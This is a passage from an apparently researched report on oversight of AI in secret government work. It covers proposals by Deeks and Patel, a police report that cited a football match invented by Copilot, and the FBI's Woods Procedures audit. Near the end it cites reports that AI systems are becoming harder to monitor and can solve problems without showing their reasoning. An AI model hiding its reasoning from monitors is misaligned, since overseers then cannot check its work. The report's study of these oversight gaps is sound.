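Deeks's main proposal is a law, modelled on the one for covert action, that would require the president to personally approve high-risk uses of national security AI, on the advice of the agencies and their lawyers, and to notify Congress. She also wants a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, and a process for agencies to review one another's high-risk tools. She wants lawyers to help decide whether to use AI for a task at all, instead of dealing with the problems afterwards. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports a lecture in which Deeks said of surrogates such as allies and technology companies that "none of them is perfect, none provides comprehensive oversight".

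These proposals would miss a lot of AI-assisted writing. Deeks thinks of high-risk AI mainly as tools that can kill people or lead to their detention. A chatbot that helps an analyst write up a ship's manifest would probably not need the president's signature, even though such a chatbot nearly caused an armed boarding.

Faiza Patel co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), she accepts Deeks's thesis but doubts several of the remedies. She points out that notification laws assume separate, reportable events. Military AI may run in the background all day, so Congress would have to decide which of the AI's many outputs it wanted to hear about. She also asks whether members and their staff have the expertise to evaluate what they receive. Deeks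 expects the surveillance court to ask for training data and error rates, but Patel isn't sure it would unless Congress required it to.

Patel thinks technology companies are unlikely to restrain the agencies, because the companies are pressing for more AI in national security. According to War on the Rocks, a national security outlet, Anthropic did try by insisting on the right to limit the use of its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, but a government memo then ordered an end to contracts with companies that impose such limits. Deeks wrote in 2020 that these surrogates can check the government only while it needs their cooperation.

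Patel has more confidence in another of Deeks's ideas, an independent expert board within the executive branch with access to classified information. She also wants stronger privacy and civil liberties offices inside the agencies, which have historically lacked the access and resources for the job. Agencies' chief AI officers have to both promote AI and make sure it is safe, and Patel suggests that Congress could separate the two roles. She recognises that this might leave the safety staff with little influence.

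Some of Patel's proposals build on a presidential memorandum of October 2024, which told agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year. She wanted agencies to publish unclassified summaries. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued a new memorandum, NSPM 11. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, the earlier framework banned some uses of AI and set minimum practices for managing risk, but the new memorandum has nothing comparable.

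### The case for keeping AI out

A more drastic answer is to keep AI out of any work that nobody outside can check. Civil liberties groups have argued for parts of this position, though none of those discussed here calls for a general ban. The *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024) told a federal privacy board that AI-assisted counter-terrorism is "simply too high stakes" to be "left solely to unaccountable and opaque internal executive branch oversight mechanisms". The two groups want agencies to stop using AI, or not start, if it is insufficiently tested or unreliable, or if it poses risks to rights or safety that nobody can effectively reduce.

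EPIC (2024) told the same board that some technology, such as facial recognition, "should not be used at all for surveillance". For generative AI, it asked for safeguards and training, and warned that invented information "could prove disastrous" in intelligence work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, comes closest to making the general argument. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, its analyst Guariglia (2026) told a congressional committee that the group opposes generative AI for mass government surveillance. One of his two reasons is that government secrecy prevents voters and Congress from finding out when the models get something wrong.

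That reason would apply to most intelligence assessments as well as to surveillance. But secrecy also hides human mistakes, and AI was not the issue in the 19 products that the CIA retracted or revised. So the argument for a ban also depends on AI leaving more errors in the finished documents than people working without it would. That could easily be true. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that AI doubles the errors in a draft. Reviewers who used to find 64% of the errors would have to find 82% to leave no more behind than before. If 30% of the errors were in a shared blind spot, they could find at most 70%.

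AI might reduce the number of errors or give analysts more time for checking. In that case a ban on AI would make secret documents worse. There seem to be no published figures on secret work that would show whether this happens. The case for a ban is strongest where insiders can't check the work either, for example because a model has sifted more material than any team could read or because nobody kept a record of what it used.

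The US government has moved the other way. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center by Toh and Ayoub (2026), warns that adopting AI without independent oversight could leave the military with ineffective and unsafe systems. Even the narrower rule that agencies should use only properly tested AI requires people who can test it. War on the Rocks reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs.

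## A restricted police report with an AI-invented football match

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, gave a local safety group a report supporting a ban on visiting football fans. The report cited a match that Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had invented. The force wrote it for a small group of officials, and the public would probably never have seen it without a leak. A newspaper, a parliamentary committee and two police watchdogs then investigated, so much is known about what each earlier check did and missed.

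The fans supported Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. There had been serious disorder when the club played Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. Birmingham City Council was formally responsible for the decision on away fans and took advice from a safety advisory group, which included council officials, councillors and the police. On 16 October the group decided that away fans should get no tickets. The Prime Minister called this the wrong decision, and the group arranged to reconsider it on 24 October. The group's chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing for that meeting.

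For a big event, British police put a gold commander in charge of strategy and a silver commander in charge of tactics. Bronze commanders run particular parts of the operation, such as intelligence.

### How the match got into the report

Craig Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, explained in a letter to Parliament how the match got into the report. On 5 September 2025, the force's Intelligence Manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK and emailed the results to the silver commander. A football officer had also searched Google. The silver commander noted the match in his plan, and the Intelligence Manager mentioned it at the first gold meeting on 17 September. The silver commander then included it in the report for the safety group, dated 23 October.

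By then the claim was almost seven weeks old and had appeared in an email, a plan and a briefing. Like the false report about the Chinese ship, it probably looked like ordinary police information.

According to the report, Maccabi had played West Ham United, a London club, on 9 November 2023. Anyone could have checked this, because football results are public. The planning team also had a practical reason to call police in London, who would have had recent experience of the same fans if the match had been real. A call would have exposed the mistake, but none of the official accounts mentions one. The force did ask Dutch police about the Amsterdam match, but apparently did not ask anyone who had policed Maccabi's more recent European matches.

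### Eight errors

The Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate, an independent body that reviews how well forces work, to examine the force's evidence. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the inspectorate's head, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. All except the West Ham match concern the trouble in Amsterdam.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
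|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders told inspectors 1,200; the force's own records had about 2,000 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The claim merged several sources and was wrongly stated as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities the day before the match | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
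| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police spoke of one flag; official Dutch reports had three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports had one reported assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

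The West Ham match is a fabrication, and the claim about the army merges sources. The figure of 5,000 officers may do the same, because the Dutch commanders said they had mentioned that number about an Israeli match in Paris. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption". Most of the other errors are overstatements, but the one about the river reverses who attacked whom. All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder there look worse or the Maccabi fans look more to blame.

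A careful reader could have spotted one problem without secret evidence. On 10 October the gold commander wrote to the chair of the safety group that 2,000 Dutch officers were deployed. Two weeks later the written report put the number at 5,000. The chair had received both documents.

### Which errors came from Copilot

Cooke traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. One interviewee told his inspectors that a Copilot search had produced it, and called it "an AI hallucination". Cooke did not attribute any of the Amsterdam errors to AI.

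Five weeks later, the Home Affairs Committee, the group of MPs that oversees policing, reported confidential evidence in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The MPs found that an AI search had supplied some of the questionable information in the 10 October letter, and that the false claims about fans in the written report were partly AI-generated.

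The committee did not specify which of the eight errors it meant. It supported the point by citing an answer Guildford gave when MPs questioned him about the 500 to 600 fans, the army links and the people in the river, so it may have had some of those in mind. The invented match alone gave no reason to think the fans were violent, but a claim that hundreds of them had hunted Muslims could easily have decided the matter. If Copilot produced that claim, AI contributed a much more serious error than the invented match. The evidence is confidential, so outside readers can't check the committee's finding either.

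Some claims may no longer be traceable. Nobody recorded the main conversation with Dutch police, a video call on 1 October. The officer who took part made handwritten notes, turned them into an email eight days later and then disposed of the notes. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said or how the officer had understood it. A false statement about Amsterdam could therefore have come from a misunderstanding on the call, from Copilot, or from an officer who combined the two.

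### Checks inside the force

The force had an intelligence structure that was supposed to validate this kind of material. Cooke found that some of the information in the written report had never been through it, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson, the head of the force's football unit, explained the difference between information and intelligence in his evidence to MPs, transcribed in the Home Affairs Committee's *Football Policing* (2026). Information, he said, can be anything that helps officers decide, including a conversation or something they found online, while intelligence has been assessed in some way. A safety group that received both in one document would have had trouble telling them apart.

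A proper intelligence review might not have caught the West Ham match, because the Intelligence Manager had run the search that produced it. The force had already gathered official Dutch reports on the disorder in Amsterdam, and those reports contradicted the draft's claims about the river and the injured officers. An analyst who compared the draft with them line by line would have found both mistakes without calling anyone.

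Senior officers didn't stop the errors either. According to Cooke, the silver commander appears to have had approval from the most senior level of the force when he repeated the inaccurate statements from the 10 October letter. Cooke did not describe what the approval involved, but he said a recommendation this unusual should have faced more challenge within the force.

### The peer review

After the decision on 16 October, the force asked the UK Football Policing Unit, a national police body, to review its intelligence and decision-making. The unit completed its peer review on 21 October, two days before the date on the written report, so it could not have caught errors that first appeared in that report. But the 10 October letter already contained false claims, and the West Ham match had been in the force's plans since September.

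Nothing in the Home Affairs Committee's account suggests that the reviewers noticed either problem. The review identified the Amsterdam disorder as the "tipping point" in the decision to ban the fans. It also recorded useful intelligence that some people in Birmingham had talked of arming themselves against Maccabi supporters, a threat the force later played down to MPs. But the review seems to have accepted the force's version of Amsterdam. It even gave the wrong date for the call with Dutch police, as the MP Paul Kohler pointed out at the January hearing.

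The reviewers weren't very independent. On 8 October the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had asked the unit how likely a ban was. Four minutes later the unit replied that the working assumption was that there would be no away fans, and that it suspected this would be the final outcome. Guildford also named the unit among the partners that contribute to the force's assessments, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*. It would have been awkward for the unit to find serious faults in an assessment it might have contributed to and a decision it had expected.

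The public could not read the peer review either until MPs published it on 6 January 2026, according to *Football Policing* (2025), UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's documents.

### The safety group and the commissioner

The safety group twice asked for better evidence. On 9 October its chair wrote that there had been "challenge" to the proposed ban and asked for a "slightly more clear rationale". The reply was the 10 October letter, which contained false claims. Before the meeting on 24 October, the chair asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". He received the report with all eight errors.

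These were sensible requests, but the group relied on the police to answer them accurately. The Home Affairs Committee pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record, so the group could have compared the police account with other sources. The committee thought the group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for a justification afterwards, which let the police "further harden their evidence". The resulting document was longer and had more errors, which shows that a reviewer who asks for more support without checking it can make a document worse.

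The group's members were also poorly placed to challenge the police. Cooke noted that the police had sent an unusually large and senior delegation to the meetings and had argued so forcefully that members had little choice but to accept a ban. Some of the councillors in the group had campaigned against the match. The MPs found no proof that the decision was politically motivated but could not rule it out.

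The next check was Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account. He asked for the safety group's documents on 17 October, had several briefings from the force, and read the peer review and information about the Amsterdam disorder. On 20 November he wrote to the MPs and raised no concerns about the evidence.

Foster appeared before them on 1 December. He said he had asked Guildford to explain inconsistencies and was still making inquiries, but was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session he quoted at length from an official Dutch report that contradicted the force. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he seemed to put defending the chief constable ahead of holding him to account. Of the five premises, he clearly met the first, access to evidence, but seems to have fallen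 short on willingness to report a fault. Cooke was a little kinder to Foster, noting that the force had not briefed him proactively, which limited what he could do.

### The leak, and who noticed the match

The written report contained sensitive intelligence that the force should have removed before giving it to the safety group. Someone then leaked it to the media. On 23 November, 17 days after the match, the Sunday Times reported that it had a copy. It had asked Dutch police about the report, and they did not recognise parts of the account. Cooke thought this was partly to be expected, because the report drew on several sources besides the Dutch call. But the newspaper had found a serious weakness by asking the Dutch police, which every earlier reviewer could have tried.

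The day after the article appeared, the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2025), wrote to Guildford to ask where the intelligence had come from and how confident he was in it. She mentioned evidence that the force had given the Home Office privately, so officials had been relying on at least some of this material before a journalist questioned it. In his reply, Guildford pointed to the meeting with the Dutch police (West Midlands Police, *CC Letter to Sarah Jones MP*, 2025).

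Neither Cooke nor the MPs name the person who first noticed that the West Ham match was fictitious. The error was known by 1 December, when Guildford admitted that the claim was "completely wrong". There is no sign that any official check caught it between 5 September and the leak. A reader of the leaked report most likely found it, but someone inside the force could also have spotted it once the document was being criticised.

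### Two denials

MPs suspected AI early. At the hearing on 1 December, recorded in the Home Affairs Committee's *Football Policing* (2025), Guildford blamed the false match on "social media scraping". Kohler asked whether the force had done an AI search and pasted in the result, and Guildford denied it.

He returned on 6 January 2026 and said the force had got to the bottom of the matter. "We do not use AI," he told the MPs, as quoted in JOE's *Police chief admits misleading MPs*. He now said that an officer had found nothing in the system football officers normally use and had searched Google instead. The committee's chair, Dame Karen Bradley, asked whether he meant Google's AI function. He replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. He had also told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report.

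He said he learned on 9 January that the football officer had used Copilot. On 12 January he wrote to the committee to correct the record and apologise. His explanation on 6 January had been partly right, because the officer had also used Google.

The Home Affairs Committee found that nobody had told Guildford about Copilot before the January hearing, although people inside the force had disclosed its use by then. It therefore concluded that he had not misled MPs on purpose. But it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because MPs had asked him specifically about AI five weeks before and he still hadn't found out where the claim came from.

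Nobody had authorised the use of Copilot. MPs heard in a Commons statement on the committee's findings that the force was still considering whether to use AI at the time (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Someone who has used an unauthorised tool has a reason to keep quiet about it, and a chief constable can't correct a wrong answer if the person who knows it is wrong says nothing.

On 14 January the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she no longer had confidence in Guildford, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). He retired soon afterwards.

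### What it took to establish the facts

The inspectors who found the eight errors had about 200 documents and conducted 20 interviews. They watched recordings of the police's gold meetings and listened to what officers had told the safety group. They spoke to the Dutch commanders, obtained documents from them and compared these with the force's claims. A newspaper with one leaked document could show that something was wrong, but it would have struggled to learn that the force's own records gave the number of officers as 2,000, not the 5,000 in its report.

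The MPs had considerable powers too, but they struggled to get information at first. They wrote to the force on 4 November, and its reply on 21 November left out the full risk assessment they had requested. They eventually obtained intelligence logs and recordings, some in confidence. The committee doesn't normally examine a single force's operational decisions, but did so here because of the public interest and because it was unhappy with the force's first answers.

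The timing also depended on outside attention. On 31 October, Mahmood had commissioned a general inspection of police advice to safety groups. On 27 November, four days after the Sunday Times article, she asked Cooke to review the Birmingham evidence rapidly. His letter followed seven weeks later. The inspectors made the most thorough check, but they examined this document closely only after it had leaked.

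Cooke described his findings as preliminary. His letter included no voices from Birmingham's Muslim community, according to Middle East Eye's *Muslim voices excluded*. This gap in his method is a serious problem for his treatment of local tensions and of how the force weighed them, but it has much less bearing on whether West Ham played Maccabi or how many officers the Dutch police deployed.

### How much the AI mattered

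The safety group first decided on the ban on 16 October, a week before the date on the written report, so it can't have read about the invented match in that report before making the decision. Cooke also found that the police's oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat the false claims from the 10 October letter.

The AI errors may still have influenced the ban. The match had come up at the gold meeting in September, and the chair of the safety group had the letter, with its partly AI-derived claims, before the decision. Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided to recommend a ban. The group then used the written report to reconsider the ban, and kept it in place. The errors may have helped to prevent a reversal, but nobody has shown that the group would have decided differently without them.

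Human bias explains a lot of what happened. Cooke concluded that the force suffered from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes, and the MPs agreed. The force had a bad experience with visiting fans of Legia Warsaw in 2023 and wanted to avoid a repeat. It had also received strong intelligence of tension and calls to protest in Birmingham, so the fixture was risky. Officers who expected trouble from Maccabi supporters would have found an exaggerated story about Amsterdam easy to believe, whether it came from a Dutch colleague or from a chatbot. Having more officers with the same expectations check the report probably wouldn't have helped much, because they would have shared the same blind spot.

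The case is also a single, unusual example. The ban was a diplomatic and political controversy, the report leaked, and MPs took an interest. If Copilot had invented a fixture for a report on an obscure match, the error might still be undiscovered. The case shows that a false claim can get past several layers of checking, but not how often that happens.

### Investigations and new rules

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates alleged police wrongdoing, opened its own inquiry in January 2026 and has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. On 26 August it announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The senior officer played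 a lead role in compiling the written report and allegedly failed to ensure its accuracy. Guildford may have had oversight of the document and failed to ensure due diligence. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026, under Cooke's successor, Michelle Skeer. It called for a government review of public safety at events and made 36 further recommendations, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Several concern AI. The inspectorate said the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, should update its guidance on intelligence to cover AI, and chief constables should put strong quality checks on any intelligence or risk assessment that AI helped to produce. It also said new guidance for safety groups, due by the end of the year,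 should tell members and event organisers to declare their use of AI and always have a person verify AI-generated material.

A rule requiring staff to declare AI use would have addressed one failure in Birmingham, where the chief constable and the safety group didn't know that Copilot was involved. But it would work only if staff obeyed it, and in this case someone had already used AI without authorisation. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, and that ban also depends on staff obeying it. It is harder to judge whether human verification would help, because many people handled the claim about the invented match in September and October. They needed to look up the fixture, and the new guidance will be more useful if it tells staff what to check a claim against.

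## Source files, supervisors and machine checkers

The police in Birmingham did not have to show their evidence for the claim about the West Ham match, and their only evidence was a chatbot's answer. A *source file* is a record, kept with a document, that links each factual statement to its evidence. The FBI has required one for its secret surveillance applications since 2001. A supervisor also has to check the file and sign for it, and lawyers later recheck a sample of applications.

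These are ordinary checks, but the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) documented them unusually well in its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). People wrote all the applications the audit examined, before chatbots were in use, so it is evidence about the checking method and not about AI.

### The Woods Procedures

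Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the FBI can secretly wiretap or search someone if a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court finds probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Only the government appears before the judge, who has to rely on its word that the facts are right. A defendant can sometimes challenge an ordinary criminal wiretap later, but FISA orders have generally not faced that kind of challenge.

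In November 2000 the court complained about errors in 75 counter-terrorism applications. The FBI responded the following April with a set of rules meant to make applications "scrupulously accurate". The rules take their name from the FBI lawyer who devised them, Michael Woods, according to CERL (2021), a centre for ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania. They fit into the application process like this:

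1. The case agent, who runs the investigation, sets out the facts in a request form, and officials at several levels of the FBI approve it.
2. A lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division drafts the application with the agent's help.
3. The agent builds the source file, known as a Woods File. It must contain a document supporting every factual statement, and FBI policy asks for the "most authoritative documents" that exist. The agent also searches FBI databases for any criminal investigation of the target and any past work as an FBI informant. If the application relies on an informant, someone such as the informant's handler has to confirm what it says about the informant's reliability.
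4. When the text is final, the agent makes sure that the file still supports it and signs a form.
5. The agent's supervisor reviews the file, confirms that it supports every statement, and signs the same form.
6. A manager at headquarters verifies, under penalty of perjury, any facts that only headquarters can check. Some evidence is so restricted that the agent may not be able to put a copy in the file.

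The application then goes to senior officials and the court. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days. To renew it, the agent has to verify every fact again, including those carried over from the last application.

A good source file lets a reviewer check each claim in a document without knowing much about the case, but it can't show what the document leaves out. The imaginary report on the foreign factory could have a perfect Woods File, with a photograph for the tanks and a transcript for the phone call, and still omit the informant who said the plant made fertiliser.

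### What the auditors found

The audit grew out of an earlier investigation into the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The inspector general found seven errors or omissions in the first surveillance application and ten more in the three renewals, according to *The FBI's FISA Mess* (Orpett and Wittes, 2021). The Justice Department later conceded that two of the four applications had lacked probable cause. One error was an inflated description of Christopher Steele, a source whose reports the applications relied on. The rules required agents to check this description with Steele's handler, but they didn't. The handler told investigators that he would not have approved it.

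DOJ OIG visited eight FBI field offices to find out whether the Page case was an exception. Its auditors examined 29 applications to monitor Americans, approved between late 2014 and 2019, and tried to trace each factual statement to a supporting document. They chose the applications by judgment, not at random, so the results can't be generalized to the 3,399 such applications the FBI made in those five years.

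None of the 29 applications fully complied with the rules. The FBI couldn't find the original file for four of them, and for three of those it didn't know whether a file had ever existed. In the other 25, the auditors noted an average of about 20 possible problems per application, with about 65 in the worst one.

The court then demanded an account of the errors, so FBI lawyers rechecked all 29 applications against the Bureau's wider records. The Justice Department eventually notified the court of 209 errors, about seven per application, though two applications had none. Another 209 statements (the matching number is a coincidence) lacked adequate support in the file, but the FBI later found evidence for them elsewhere.

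The department judged four of the errors material to the court's finding on probable cause. One application reported that a target had voiced support for an organisation but omitted evidence that the remarks were meant to provoke the police. Another described support for a cause as support for a group. In one case, some of the evidence that a target used a financial account was years older than the date in the application. The fourth error was a missing statement about an informant's reliability.

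The department classed the other 205 as non-material:

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement departs from its source | 93 | The target returned from the country under suspicion; the document named a country on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | November 2015 for a review of records done in July |
| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" for "I'll be ready" |
| No support found anywhere | 17 | A tip came from the target's relative; the file showed only that a source had passed it on |
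| Wrong source named | 15 | Social media credited with something an informant had reported |

The auditors' notes led to the discovery of 162 of the 209 errors. Their careful outside audit still missed the other 47, which the FBI's lawyers found when they went over the same applications again.

The FBI also inventoried its source files for more than 7,000 applications dating from January 2015 to March 2020. At least 183 files, or about 2.6%, were missing or incomplete. The FBI had no clear rule about where to keep them or for how long, and field offices thought some had been misplaced when agents transferred. Some agents kept a single file for a whole series of renewals and removed documents once the latest version no longer included the statements they supported, which left no record of the support for those statements in earlier versions. In late 2020 the department told the court that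 the FBI had accounted for all its files, but didn't say how many the FBI had only just repaired or rebuilt.

### Why supervisors and later reviews hadn't fixed it

Most supervisors left only a signature as a record of their review. DOJ OIG generally found no comments to the agent and no sign that anyone had traced a statement to its supporting document, so it couldn't tell whether supervisors had checked badly or hardly checked at all.

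A supervisor who trusts the agent and has other cases waiting might skimp on checking, because the work is slow and dull. The first 14 applications that the FBI rechecked contained about 2,651 factual statements, or roughly 190 each, and its reviewers flagged 64 of the statements as wrong. A supervisor would therefore have had to trace about 40 correct statements for every error. If each statement took five minutes, which is a guess, one application would take two working days.

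Supervisors also know the investigation well, which makes them efficient reviewers but prone to confirmation bias. The auditors suggested that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the file.

The accuracy reviews should have exposed all this years earlier. Every six months, a lawyer in each FBI field office reviewed one or two active applications. Lawyers from the National Security Division also visited 25 to 30 offices a year and reviewed at least one application in each. Even if all 56 field offices had reviewed two applications every time, they would have covered only about one in six of the FBI's applications each year. Even so, the 34 review reports that the auditors read listed about 390 problems.

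Very little happened next. FBI lawyers had to tell the National Security Division only about errors they considered potentially material, and the reports listed none of the 390 as such. Many reports didn't show whether anyone had corrected the problems. The Division's periodic reports on trends in its own findings took between 11 months and two years to appear, didn't cover 2015, and didn't examine why the errors kept happening. One official said the Division didn't plan to follow up on its recommendations because it had no authority to make the FBI act on them. Nobody at FBI headquarters was responsible for whether the procedures worked.

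The Division also told offices in advance which applications it would examine, and FBI policy recommended that supervisors recheck the files before the review. The reviewers still found many errors, so supervisors either didn't recheck the files or missed the errors again.

### Whether the errors mattered

The FBI and the Justice Department stressed that none of the 209 errors had undermined a finding of probable cause. Orpett and Wittes largely accept this. They argue that most of the mistakes were technical, that the audit found no political bias or deliberate abuse, and that it showed flaws in a safeguard rather than a pattern of the FBI misleading the court. Even so, they call the errors intolerable in a process this secret and intrusive. Their article mistakenly gives the share of missing files as ".03 percent" instead of about 2.6%, but anyone can correct this because both the article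 and the audit are public.

Some agents thought the exercise was a distraction. One field office complained to the auditors about having to produce "picture perfect Woods binders that literally support every granular fact". The complaint has some merit, because reviewers have limited time, and checking for misquoted pleasantries leaves them less of it to examine whether an informant is lying.

DOJ OIG replied that the FBI had played down the errors. The FBI's July 2020 press statement about the 201 non-material errors known at the time mentioned misspelled words and slight date inaccuracies, but not that 124 of the errors were neither typing errors nor wrong dates. DOJ OIG also had evidence that field offices were poor judges of their own mistakes. In 30 cases, staff denied making an error and Justice Department lawyers later decided that they had made one. One of these errors was a material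 omission, which the field office had dismissed as "subjective".

Orpett and Wittes are probably right that most of the 209 errors changed nothing, but the true number of material errors could easily be higher than four. The department and the FBI decided which of their own errors were material, and the auditors didn't judge this independently. The auditors also didn't set out to look for omitted evidence, although two of the four material errors were omissions.

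### Reforms, and how little is known about their results

The FBI changed the procedures in July 2021. Agents now have to identify each factual statement that needs a supporting document, for example by numbering it, and a Justice Department lawyer confirms that they haven't missed any. Supervisors have to review every statement with its evidence, including in renewals. The agent who knows the case now swears to the application, instead of a headquarters manager who typically didn't know the case in depth. The National Security Division no longer gives advance notice of which applications it will review, and FBI lawyers no longer choose which ones they review themselves.

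The Division had also begun "completeness reviews" in May 2020, in which lawyers look for important facts that an application left out. These reviews address the main weakness of a source file, but they take a lot of time because someone has to search the wider case records. In the six months to February 2021, the Division reviewed 42 applications this way.

Source files are now mostly electronic. The Department of Justice's *Motion for Relief from the Court's March 5, 2020 Order* (2023) describes a system that lists and links to the documents behind each fact, so a reviewer in any field office can open them. That should make files harder to lose and much quicker to check. The department asked to stop filing regular progress reports on the technology. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC, 2023) still wanted to hear about material developments, and it ordered the department to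 prepare public versions of the papers. Congress's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) added a small safeguard by having the judge who approved surveillance of an American also decide, where practicable, whether to extend it. That judge may notice if the government's account changes.

It is hard to tell whether applications have become more accurate. The 2023 motion says that the department sends the court the results of its accuracy reviews every six months, but it gives no figures. There seems to be no public error rate to compare with the audit's seven errors per application.

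The available results concern a different activity, FBI staff's searches of a database of communications collected from foreigners abroad. According to the homeland security news site HSToday, the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, created in 2020, found that 96% of searches complied with the rules after a series of reforms, up 14% from its first audit. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) also found far fewer improper searches than a few years earlier, and most of the remaining ones came from slips such as typing errors. The reforms included supervisors' approval before a search for an American, written justifications, and penalties for repeated negligence. The results suggest that the FBI can improve its compliance when staff face real consequences, but checking whether someone had a good reason to search is simpler than checking 190 facts.

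The review raised two worries about the future. FBI staff were running fewer searches, and some officials feared that they were avoiding searches they should run. The Office of Internal Auditing had never had enough staff, and in March 2025 its employees learned that it would become part of another division and lose its senior post. *FBI closes unit that watched for misuse of national security surveillance*, in the British newspaper The Independent, describes this change as a closure.

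### Standards for intelligence analysis

Intelligence assessments go through a looser process than surveillance applications. The main American rulebook is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets nine tradecraft standards for analysts. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. The directive also defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. A companion, Directive 206, requires citations.

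These directives are stricter about an analyst's reasoning than the Woods Procedures are about an agent's. An analyst is supposed to consider innocent explanations for a target's behaviour, while an agent could support every sentence of an application without considering one. The directives are less strict about individual facts. A citation identifies the report a claim came from, but neither directive requires a file with a document supporting each statement, or a supervisor's signature confirming that the documents match the statements.

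AI makes it easier to satisfy most of these standards through wording alone, because a language model can write "likely" in the right place or mention an alternative hypothesis without good evidence for doing so. One of the nine standards requires accurate judgments, but a reviewer often can't assess accuracy until the outcome is known.

### What changes when AI writes the draft

FBI supervisors let hundreds of errors through when people wrote every word. AI speeds up drafting, but not necessarily the work of checking drafts against the evidence. If a supervisor receives twice as many pages and has the same number of hours, they have half as much time to check each page.

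AI-assisted text also looks more polished, so reviewers get less warning of serious errors. A reviewer who finds a garbled quotation on page two has a reason to read page three more carefully. AI would probably have removed most of the 38 harmless typing errors in the audited applications, while leaving many of the 93 departures from the source or adding new ones.

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for people's tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. The risk is probably greatest with a tool that is nearly always right, because a reviewer who has checked 40 correct statements in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The FBI supervisors were in roughly that position even without AI. As models improve, errors will become rarer, and reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain. There seem to be no published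 trials in which cleared staff reviewed AI-written secret documents containing known errors, so the size of this effect on classified work is unknown.

People can also lose track of where a draft came from, as happened with the invented football match and the Chinese ship's cargo. A strict source file is a good defence if the agency insists on the most authoritative document. The email that passed on Copilot's answer in Birmingham would not have met that requirement.

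A source file protects much less if someone compiles it after the AI has written the draft. An agent who collects documents first and writes from them has a record of what the text rests on. If the agent instead starts from a finished draft and looks for a document to attach to each sentence, the file looks the same, but the agent chose the searches to fit the draft. In a large archive, a search will turn up something that appears to support almost any plausible claim. FBI offices did something similar by hand when they rebuilt missing files for applications that the court had approved years before. A file compiled this way can show that support exists, but not that anyone weighed it against the contrary evidence.

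An agency that uses AI to draft would therefore need to save more than the old procedures required. It should keep the analyst's instructions, the documents the model had access to, the ones it actually retrieved, and its first draft before anyone edited it. A reviewer could then see which reports the model had passed over. A model's displayed reasoning is not a dependable source file, because models are getting harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that one of them solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes.

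### Using AI to check AI

The work that supervisors skipped is tedious and repetitive, and for some errors it is clearly a good idea to give it to a machine. Ordinary software can look up whether a cited report exists. Comparing a statement with a document takes some understanding of language, but an AI checker could do it for all 190 statements in an application.

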